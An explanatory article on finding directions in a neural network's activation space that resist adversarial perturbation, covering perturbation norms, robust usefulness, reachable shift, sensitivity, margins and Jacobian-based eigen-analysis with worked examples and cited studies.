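# Finding directions in a neural network's feature space that withstand perturbation

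## What it means for a direction to be robust

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. An image classifier turns pixel brightnesses into one score per class, such as "cat" or "truck". A language model turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers computed in between are the network's activations. Research on robust directions is about which patterns in these activations hold steady when someone slightly alters the input or the activations themselves. The aims are to build classifiers that an attacker cannot easily fool and to find out which internal patterns of a language model affect its output.

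### Activations, directions and readings

For a given input, the activations of one layer form a vector z of d numbers. The layer's feature space is the d-dimensional space containing these vectors. A direction in that space is a unit vector u, meaning a vector of length one. An input's reading along u is the dot product u · z, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If z is (3, 4), the reading along (1, 0) is 3, the activation of the first neuron, and the reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 5, a weighted sum of both neurons' activations.

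A typical classifier's last step measures features along one direction for each class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) describes the usual design, in which a stack of nonlinear layers ends in a penultimate "representation layer", and a linear classifier uses that layer's activations, z, to choose a class. The linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class, and the class's score is w · z + b. This score is the component of z along the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w and shifted by b. The network picks the class with the highest score.

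There is an old argument for studying directions in general and not only single neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) concluded that most of the information about what an image shows is held in the space of activations as a whole, more than in the individual units. The argument is stronger for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, so the stream is always the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream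 therefore has no special status, and finding meaning there requires looking for directions.

In a d-dimensional space, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network may use many more meaningful directions than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles, which they call superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings along other features' directions also shift a little. In large language models, superposition is still more a common assumption than an established fact.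 *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) still calls the evidence for it indirect.

### Perturbations and their size

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. Any claim about resisting these perturbations needs a limit on their size, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck.

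Researchers mostly use two norms to limit the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may change every value in an 8-bit image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is also common for CIFAR-10 and is a good deal stricter, since changing all 3,072 values in an image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

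Such small perturbations can still change a reading a lot. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a dot product. In the simplest case, the features are the pixel values themselves, and the direction u has 3,072 coordinates of equal magnitude, about 0.018. An attacker who moves each pixel value by 8/255, up where u is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the reading by about 1.74, because every contribution has the same sign. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the shift averages zero and is typically about 0.03 in size. The attack therefore shifts the reading about 55 times as much as the noise does, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

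Withstanding noise is weak evidence that a direction is robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits with random noise added to the pixels. The networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered to fool them, about the same as a network trained without noise (89%). Training on altered digits lowered the error rate to 18% for a simple one-step attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real images and their attacked versions lie in different linear regions of a network, with more nonlinearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The dot-product arithmetic is still correct for a linear function of the pixels, but a deep network's activations depend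 on the pixels nonlinearly, so an attacker has to search. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full limit in the direction that raises the error. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) study a more powerful version called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.

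Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means little unless the type and size of the attack are stated. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, as the test researchers trust most. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used AutoAttack results to compare defended classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the most robust classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench (in entries up to 2024) had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from network design. The 98 defended classifiers on this track averaged 12.0 points below the best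 ordinary model, but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Because defended classifiers lose clean accuracy, a method that claims to pick out robust directions should report both clean and robust accuracy.

### Covariance and the Jacobian

The search for directions often uses the feature covariance matrix, which describes how activations spread over a dataset. Each entry is the average product of two coordinates, usually after subtracting each coordinate's mean. We can use the matrix to compute the variance of the readings along any direction, which measures how widely they differ from one input to another. Its eigenvectors are called the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest spread, the next is the direction of greatest spread at right angles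 to the first, and so on.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's later values with respect to its earlier ones, and it gives a good estimate of the effect of any sufficiently small change to those earlier values. Two Jacobians matter for a chosen layer. The Jacobian from the input to the layer's activations shows how much a small change in the pixels changes each activation. The Jacobian from the activations to the output shows how much a small movement in feature space changes the scores or probabilities. People use "robust" to describe both parts of the network, but they mean different things by it.

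### Stable readings and low sensitivity

A direction has a stable reading if the allowed perturbations of the input change the reading along it only slightly. This depends only on the layers up to and including the chosen one, not on what later layers do with the reading.

A direction has low sensitivity if moving a layer's activations along it hardly changes the network's output. Sensitivity depends on the later layers, so an experimenter measures it by overwriting the activations at the chosen layer and running the layers after it. The altered activations don't have to be ones that some input would produce.

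Directions with low sensitivity are easy to find and often useless. In a classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions. That leaves at least 502 dimensions in which the activations can move any distance without changing any score. Every direction in those dimensions is perfectly robust in the sense of low sensitivity, but the classifier uses none of them.

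A direction's stability matters only if the direction also carries information about the class. The average brightness of a photograph is very stable, since an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can shift the average by at most 8/255. But photographs of cats are about as bright as photographs of dogs, so a classifier that relied on brightness to tell them apart would be wrong about half the time, even without an attack.

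An attacker can change the output by changing a direction's reading when that reading is unstable and the output is highly sensitive to it. A defender can make the reading stable or make the output depend on it less. The resulting loss of clean accuracy depends on how much the direction contributed to correct answers.

The two senses of robustness lead people to look for different directions. Someone defending an image classifier wants to find and keep informative directions with stable readings, while someone studying a language model often wants directions with high sensitivity, because the model's later computation responds to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call sensitivity "the inverse of robustness", and the model is less robust along their candidate features than along mixtures of those features.

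### Where the question comes from

Interest in stable readings owes most to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary datasets contain patterns that do predict the class but that a small attack can reverse. Many researchers had previously seen adversarial examples as a kind of malfunction, caused by too little data or the oddities of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, so the reading along a direction is a feature. Standard training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it, so the network can come to rely on brittle features that make it both accurate and vulnerable to attack.

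Two classes with bell-shaped distributions show how covariance affects robustness. Suppose the values along direction A average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while those along direction B average +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions separate the classes equally well. The best classifier for unaltered data divides each difference in means by the variance, so it gives B ten times the weight of A. An attacker who can move the features by 0.2 has little effect along A, where the average falls from 1 to 0.8, but the same shift along B moves the average of one class to that of the other. In this model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's limit, which is the same in every direction, and the spread of the data, which varies by direction.

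Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal does not cover every adversarial example, and cite attacks designed to avoid predictive features altogether. Robust and brittle features also probably cannot be cleanly separated. Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which only brittle features predicted the label, then tested them on CIFAR-10 images altered so that only robust features did. The classifiers scored 21% to 23% on most of these test sets, where guessing gives 10%. With a stricter control, in which robust features pointed to the wrong class, the score fell to between 11% and 14%. That is only slightly better than guessing, though the misleading robust features were working against the classifier. Springer and colleagues conclude that many brittle features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, discarding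 every unstable direction also discards some information about those patterns.

The study of sensitivity in language models began with superposition, in which features can interfere with each other. A network that computes with such features should be able to suppress small, spurious shifts while still responding to real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They moved residual-stream activations by increasing amounts and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Small movements had little effect (an activation plateau), and movements towards another real activation changed the output at shorter distances than movements in random directions. Measuring sensitivity therefore looked like a way to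 learn, without labelled data, which directions a model uses.

Within months, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a problem with this comparison. Moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original one, and this subtraction alone has a large effect on the output. When the directions left out the original activation, most of the difference between real and random directions disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying that he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions. Sensitivity does vary with direction, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found differences of up to about 70-fold between the least and most responsive directions when they measured output change by KL divergence. It is harder to show that a direction is sensitive for the supposed reason.

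This history suggests starting with a definition that specifies the layer, the allowed perturbation and the meaning of "robust". One can then compute candidate directions from derivatives or from the covariance, or obtain them by training. The candidates should then be compared with baselines, such as random directions with the same covariance as real activations, since a direction can look stable or sensitive only because of how the data are spread. Directions that pass can be used to defend a classifier or to monitor and steer a language model.

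## How to measure robustness along a direction

Researchers can score a candidate direction in several ways, and the scores can rank the same directions differently. Robust usefulness and reachable shift measure how stable a direction's reading is when the input is attacked. To compute local sensitivity and margin, researchers instead move the activations and measure how the output responds. In the formulas below, z(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer for input x, u is the direction, and δ is any perturbation within the stated limit.

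### Robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues ask whether a feature still predicts the class under attack. They label two classes y = +1 and y = −1, then shift and scale the feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. For a direction u, the feature f(x) is u · z(x) after this rescaling.

usefulness = average over the data of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average over the data of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)

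In the earlier two-class example, the readings along direction B were ten times smaller than those along A, but after rescaling both directions have a usefulness of about 0.71. Under the same attack, robust usefulness is about 0.57 along A and −0.71 along B. The minus sign means that the average reading points to the wrong class. For more than two classes, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the feature one value per class and averages the value for the correct class.

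The measure needs labelled data and a separate attack for every pair of input and direction. With a 20-step attack, testing 512 directions on 1,000 images takes about ten million forward and backward passes through the early layers.

Ilyas and colleagues point out a weakness in their definition of a useful non-robust feature. Adding a stable, informative reading to an unstable, uninformative one gives a sum that predicts the class but that an attacker can reverse. This sum meets the definition, although all of its information comes from the stable part. They argue that their experiments rule this out as an explanation of their results, because a classifier trained on such sums would not have worked on ordinary images. The problem remains for anyone who scores directions one by one, since any mixture of two directions, rescaled to length one, is also a direction.

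Usefulness also misses attacks that work through uninformative directions. Crawford and colleagues call the resulting images "adversarial bugs". To make them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, then made images that fooled the original but not the copies. A perturbation that changes a predictive pattern should affect the copies too, while one that exploits a quirk of one set of weights should not. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these images went back to the correct class, whereas 95% of images from an ordinary PGD attack kept the attacker's class. They expect most real attacks to fall between the two types. A direction with no usefulness can therefore still matter to a defender if the output is sensitive to it.

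### Reachable shift

The reachable shift leaves the label out:

reachable shift = maximum over δ of |u · z(x + δ) − u · z(x)|

To compare directions, one averages how far an attacker can move the reading on each input, then divides by the standard deviation of the reading on unaltered data. A result of 0.02 means an attacker can move the reading by a fiftieth of a standard deviation on average. A result of 2 means an attacker can move an average reading to a value that few unaltered inputs reach.

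To estimate the shift, one runs PGD on the reading itself, once to raise it and once to lower it, and keeps the larger change. This takes about twice as much compute as measuring robust usefulness, but it works on unlabelled data and on directions whose meaning is unknown. For a rescaled reading, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus the average shift an attacker can cause against the correct label.

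For small perturbations, the reachable shift can be estimated with much less compute. Let K be the Jacobian from the input to the activations. The gradient of the reading with respect to the input is then Kᵀu, which takes one backward pass to compute. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the reachable shift is about ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports this kind of estimate for whole classifiers, reporting a one-to-one relationship in practice between average gradient norms and vulnerability to attack.

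An attack gives only a lower bound on the reachable shift, so a weak attack makes directions look more stable than they are. The gradient can also be close to zero at the input but large a short distance away. A sensible approach is to screen many directions with the gradient, then run a strong attack on those that look stable. Even the exact reachable shift would not show whether a direction is informative or whether the network uses it.

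### Local sensitivity

Let J be the Jacobian from the activations to the output. Local sensitivity is the length of the vector Ju:

local sensitivity = ‖Ju‖

Sensitivity along a direction u is the rate at which the output changes as the activations start to move along u. Measuring it requires neither labels nor an attack. A single pass of forward-mode differentiation computes it, and running the later layers twice, with and without a tiny step along u, approximates it. The directions with the highest average squared sensitivity are the top eigenvectors of JᵀJ averaged over the data, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations.

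Local sensitivity describes only the effect of very small movements. On an activation plateau, like those Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2, it is low even if the output changes sharply a little further out. It also depends on which output is measured. If a classifier gives one class a probability of 99.99%, moving the activations may change the class scores a lot but the probabilities hardly at all. Since J covers only the later layers, a low value gives no information about how far an attacker can shift the reading.

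### Margin

The margin is the distance one can move along the direction before the decision changes:

margin = smallest |t| for which z(x) + t·u and z(x) get different classes

If a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w · z + b, the margin along u is |w · z + b| divided by |w · u|, which is the size of the classifier's score divided by how fast the score changes along u. Finding the margin in a deeper network requires running the later layers at a series of points along the line. The margin covers movements of any size, so it picks up sharp changes beyond a plateau. However, it doesn't measure changes too small to flip the decision, and the point where the decision flips may be far from any activation that an attacker can produce. Language models have no single decision boundary, but the plateau-breaking angle is a comparable measure for them.

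Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins along chosen directions in the input. They used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, and restricted it to those directions. PGD does not suit this purpose because it limits the perturbation to a fixed size. In their first dataset, one of the 100 dimensions separated the two classes and the rest held noise. The trained network classified every test point correctly, and its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it.

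In a three-dimensional subspace chosen at random, the median margin was 27.9, because the subspace overlapped slightly with the informative direction. Measuring margins along arbitrary directions can therefore hide large differences. This also happened on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found short margins for coarse patterns and long ones for fine patterns, but no such differences along random directions. When they trained networks on images with the coarse and fine patterns swapped, the margins roughly swapped too, so the difference in margins comes largely from the data.

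A large margin along a direction may only mean that the network doesn't use that direction. An average margin can also mislead, because it can be large even when a few inputs are very easy to attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average distance to the decision boundary, whereas the older theory of support vector machines uses the minimum.

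### Why sensitivity and reachable shift must be multiplied

Neither sensitivity nor reachable shift alone shows how much damage an attack can do through a direction. Suppose an attack changes the activations by Δz. Given d directions u₁, …, u_d at right angles to each other, we can write Δz as the sum of its components:

Δz = (u₁ · Δz) u₁ + … + (u_d · Δz) u_d

For a small change, multiplying by J gives the change in the output:

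output change ≈ (u₁ · Δz) Ju₁ + … + (u_d · Δz) Ju_d

Each term is the part of the output change that passes through one direction. Its size is the shift in that direction's reading times the length of Ju, and the shift can be no larger than the reachable shift. So, to first order:

largest output change through u ≈ sensitivity along u × reachable shift along u

Suppose an output equals 5a + 0.1b, where the readings a and b both have a standard deviation of 1. An attack can shift a by 0.02 and b by 2. It can therefore change the output by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 through a and by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 through b. The change through b is twice as large, even though the output is 50 times less sensitive to b.

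It is better to drop b, although someone who looked only at sensitivity would try to protect a and leave b alone. If the two readings are uncorrelated, b accounts for only 0.04% of the output's variance on unaltered data but two thirds of the largest possible change under attack. Dropping b would probably reduce clean accuracy only slightly, unless the close cases depended on b. The spectral score of Robust Feature Inference, a defence for image classifiers, uses the variance of the features to choose which directions to keep.

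The total damage here is at most 0.3, and less if no single perturbation can produce both shifts at once. The product is an approximation that becomes less accurate as perturbations grow. One can check it by attacking the input, keeping only the part of the activation change along u, and running the later layers on the result.

### Worst-case and average-case perturbations

Replacing the maximum over δ with an average over random perturbations measures average-case robustness instead of worst-case robustness. The difference grows with the number of dimensions, as in the earlier dot-product example. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, the distance to it in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. If an attacker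 can search within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the shortest one, which may still be hard to see.

Some measures fall between these extremes. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an input as a failure only if random perturbations cause an error with more than a chosen probability. A similar measure for a reading would report the shift that, say, 99% of random perturbations stay below. That would be a fair way to describe sensor noise but not attacks, since an attacker looks for perturbations in the remaining 1%.

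Making a network more robust to ordinary image corruptions can make it less robust to attacks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied class selectivity, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that pushed selectivity up or down, then tested them on both corrupted and attacked images. On a small version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but made the networks more vulnerable to one-step and PGD attacks.

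Leavitt and Morcos connect this result to dimensionality, which they measure as the number of principal directions needed to cover 95% of the variance. In early layers, networks with low selectivity had higher-dimensional activations. Perturbing the input also changed their activations in more dimensions, and attacks increased the dimensionality much more than corruptions did. The derivative of the output with respect to the input was larger in these networks. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading class information over many neurons dilutes the effect of ordinary corruption, but gives an attacker more neurons that respond reliably to a perturbation.

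The gain on corrupted images is modest, and Leavitt and Morcos are reluctant to generalise beyond the image classifiers they tested. The result is still a good reason to report both kinds of shift for each direction. It also shows a risk in judging directions one at a time. If an attack changes the output by 0.01 through each of 100 directions, each direction looks harmless, but the changes can add up to 1.

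### Fixing the scale, the layer and the norm

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But every reachable shift becomes ten times larger and every sensitivity ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. The reachable shift divided by the standard deviation also stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues rescale their features for this reason.

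Rescaling a single neuron can change the principal directions of the features without changing the network's output. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same, but the neuron may now dominate the feature covariance. The scale therefore has to be chosen before any search for directions, for example by using the network's original activations or coordinates with equal variance.

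How much of a direction's robustness comes from stable readings and how much from low sensitivity depends on the layer. If the features are the pixels themselves and perturbations have an ℓ2 limit of ε, the reachable shift is exactly ε in every direction, so directions differ only in sensitivity. If the features are the class scores, the sensitivity to each score is 1, so all differences lie in the reachable shift. Saying that a direction in an early layer is more stable than one in a late layer therefore means little unless we also compare their sensitivities.

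The choice of norm alone can change how directions rank. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a direction spread evenly over all the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has a reachable shift about 55 times that of a single pixel value, whereas under an ℓ2 limit the two directions are equally stable. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) notes that the worst perturbation depends heavily on the norm, and that rotating the coordinate axes does not change the ℓ2 norm.

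Measured robustness depends on the size of the perturbation, ε, as well as the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) recommends plotting robustness against ε instead of reporting it at one value. The curves for two directions can cross if the reading along one shifts steadily as ε grows, while the reading along the other stays constant until the perturbation is large enough to activate a neuron and then shifts quickly.

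### When robustness is excessive

A network should respond to perturbations that change what an image shows, but all of these measures treat a small response as good. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier whose layers can run in reverse, so they lose no information about the image. Some of its final values are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first. An attack on an ordinary network produced nearly the same effect.

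The unused directions in this classifier score perfectly on the measures above, with zero sensitivity and an infinite margin, yet they carry most of the information a person would use to recognise the object. These images differ greatly from the originals, so the experiment does not show whether the same failure occurs within the small perturbation limits used in robustness tests.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier proven robust to small perturbations can miss changes that make people read a handwritten digit differently. They altered digits to produce such changes, shifting each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy against any perturbation of that size. On 100 automatically altered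 digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human readers only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the digit has changed.

Robust usefulness has the same flaw, because y stays fixed in the formula while δ varies. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example of an overly robust feature. In this dataset, the number helps to identify an 8 and withstands perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training for robustness can push a network towards such features. On altered digits that people now labelled differently, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Jacobsen (2019) had also found, in *Exploiting Excessive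 Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that defended classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

A limit of 0.4 is very large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because networks could not withstand comparably large perturbations on harder images. They cite evidence that changes of 25/255 to 32/255, well above the usual limit of 8/255, can alter what people see in CIFAR-10 images. But a smaller limit does not remove the problem entirely, since digit classifiers trained against perturbations below 0.1 were already more vulnerable than an undefended network to changes that alter an image's meaning. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

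Anyone claiming to have found robust directions should have people label the perturbed inputs without seeing the originals. The test set should include perturbations within the stated limit that are designed to change the input's meaning, because random noise and ordinary attacks rarely change it. When people keep the original label, the readings along the directions and the classifier's output should stay nearly the same. If people agree on a new label, a classifier using only the kept directions should give that label at least as often as the original network does.

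## Finding directions from the network's derivatives

Local sensitivity, the length of Ju, scores one direction u at one input. To find directions, one can average the squared sensitivity over many inputs and use linear algebra to compute which directions make that average largest or smallest, without searching through candidates.

### The procedure

The calculation needs no labels and no attack:

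1. Choose a layer with d features, an output (such as the class scores) and a sample of inputs.
2. At each input x, compute the Jacobian J(x) from the layer to the output. With m output values, it has m rows and d columns.
3. Multiply the transpose of each Jacobian by the Jacobian itself, and average the results over the sample to get the d × d matrix M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x).
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M.

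For any direction u, uᵀMu equals the average of ‖J(x)u‖², so each eigenvalue is the mean squared sensitivity along its eigenvector. On average, the output is most sensitive along the top eigenvector. Small movements along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero barely change the output on average.

Suppose a layer has two features, the output has two values, and the sample has two inputs. At the first input, J has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so JᵀJ has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). At the second, both rows of J are (1, 1), so both rows of JᵀJ are (2, 2). The average M has rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 10, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 2. The output is therefore much more sensitive to raising both features together than to raising one and lowering the other. The two features look identical when tested one at a time, because each has a mean squared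 sensitivity of 6.

For a classifier with ten class scores, computing J takes ten backward passes per input. Language models need far more because the residual stream has thousands of coordinates. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports exact Jacobians for single transformer layers, up to 4,096 × 4,096, at 1,000 inputs per layer. These calculations use one token at a time, so they leave out the influence of other tokens. Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that result. A direction that doesn't affect the result therefore has a sensitivity of 1, not 0. A near-zero eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian means that the layer cancels changes along the corresponding direction.

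*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) treats the next layer's activations as the output. It rotates each layer's activations to line up with the eigenvectors of M, then multiplies each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that coordinates with more effect on the next layer get larger values.

### Fisher information and active subspaces

Statisticians use a closely related matrix, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in a quantity alters a probability distribution, and so limits how easily anyone could detect the change. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, applied it to images by treating a network's activations as a noisy response to the pixels. If the noise is bell-shaped, independent and equally large in every coordinate, the Fisher matrix at an image is JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian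 from the pixels to the response. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the smallest detectable change is at least a constant divided by √λ, so this lower bound is ten times smaller when the eigenvalue is 100 times larger.

When the output is a list of probabilities p, the Fisher matrix is F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the scores that the network converts into p. Moving the activations a small distance t along u changes the output by a KL divergence of about ½t²uᵀFu. The eigenvectors of F with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are therefore the most and least sensitive directions under the measure of output change used in the GPT-2 experiments. The factor diag(p) − ppᵀ shrinks to zero as one probability approaches 1, so inputs on which the network is very confident contribute little to an average of F.

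Engineers arrived at the same calculation while working out which combinations of a simulation's settings affect its result. Their output is a single number f, so J is the gradient of f, and M is the average product of the gradient and its transpose. The top eigenvectors of M span a space called the active subspace. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) proves that if the remaining eigenvalues are all zero, the derivative of f along their eigenvectors is zero everywhere, not just on average.

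In practice, one samples inputs at random, stacks their gradients into a matrix and takes its singular value decomposition (SVD), as *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) describes. The singular vectors are the eigenvectors of M. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends keeping the directions before the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, because a large gap lets a random sample identify the subspace accurately. Some functions have no such gap and so no active subspace. *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (2018) bounds the angle between the estimated and true subspaces with a chosen probability. The bound depends on the true eigenvalues and the largest possible gradient, which nobody knows for a real network, so it is more useful in theory than for checking an estimate.

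Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, applied the method inside VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. As the output, they used the classification loss, which measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are. In layers with thousands of neurons, only dozens of eigenvectors were needed to account for 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Replacing the later layers with a small model that takes only those directions as input produced a network with 24 times fewer parameters.

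The low count depends partly on the choice of output. The gradient of the loss is almost zero wherever the classifier is confident and correct, so the few inputs it gets wrong or nearly wrong dominate the average. Cui and colleagues also note that moving along a principal direction may not change the loss much.

### Starting from the input

The chosen layer can also be the input, in which case J covers the whole network and each eigenvector is a pattern of pixel changes that can be displayed as an image. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the reachable shift is ε in every direction in pixel space, so ranking directions by sensitivity also ranks them by vulnerability. This is not true at a hidden layer, where M does not measure how far an attacker can move the activations.

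The other half of the network supplies that information. If K is the Jacobian from the input to the hidden layer, the eigenvectors of the average of KKᵀ rank the hidden layer's directions by stability, with the smallest eigenvalues belonging to the most stable directions. A direction's place in this ranking does not determine its place in the other, so computing only one ranking gives only one of the two factors whose product determines the damage from an attack.

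### Directions shared across images

An average over images is only meaningful if different images share sensitive directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence that they do, using second derivatives, which measure how the decision boundary curves. They trained two convolutional classifiers, LeNet and NiN, on CIFAR-10. Near most images, the boundary was almost flat in nearly every direction and curved in a few. They collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and used an SVD to find the ones these images shared. At boundary points near 1,000 other images, LeNet's boundary curved much more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Many of these directions looked like small patches of stripes.

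Fawzi and colleagues then took the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions. Noise inside the subspace changed LeNet's predictions far more often than noise of the same size at right angles to it. The part of an adversarial perturbation inside the subspace had 64% of the perturbation's length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. Lengths at right angles combine by their squares, so these figures correspond to about 41%, 36% and 6% of the squared length. The subspace therefore contains a far larger share of an adversarial perturbation than of random noise, but more than half of the adversarial perturbation's squared length lies outside it.

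The difference between two ordinary images had only about 10% of its length in the subspace, or 1% of its squared length. Natural images vary little along these directions, even though the classifiers are highly sensitive to them. Direction B in the earlier two-class example also had a small spread and a large weight.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked whether a classifier needs such directions. For each class, they averaged the second derivatives of the boundary between that class and the others, and used the eigenvectors of the average as directions. Moving an image along a positively curved direction pushed it into the class, and moving it along a negatively curved one pushed it out. In one NiN classifier, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed its label to "frog". The effect of moving along a given direction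 had much the same shape whichever image they started from. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range.

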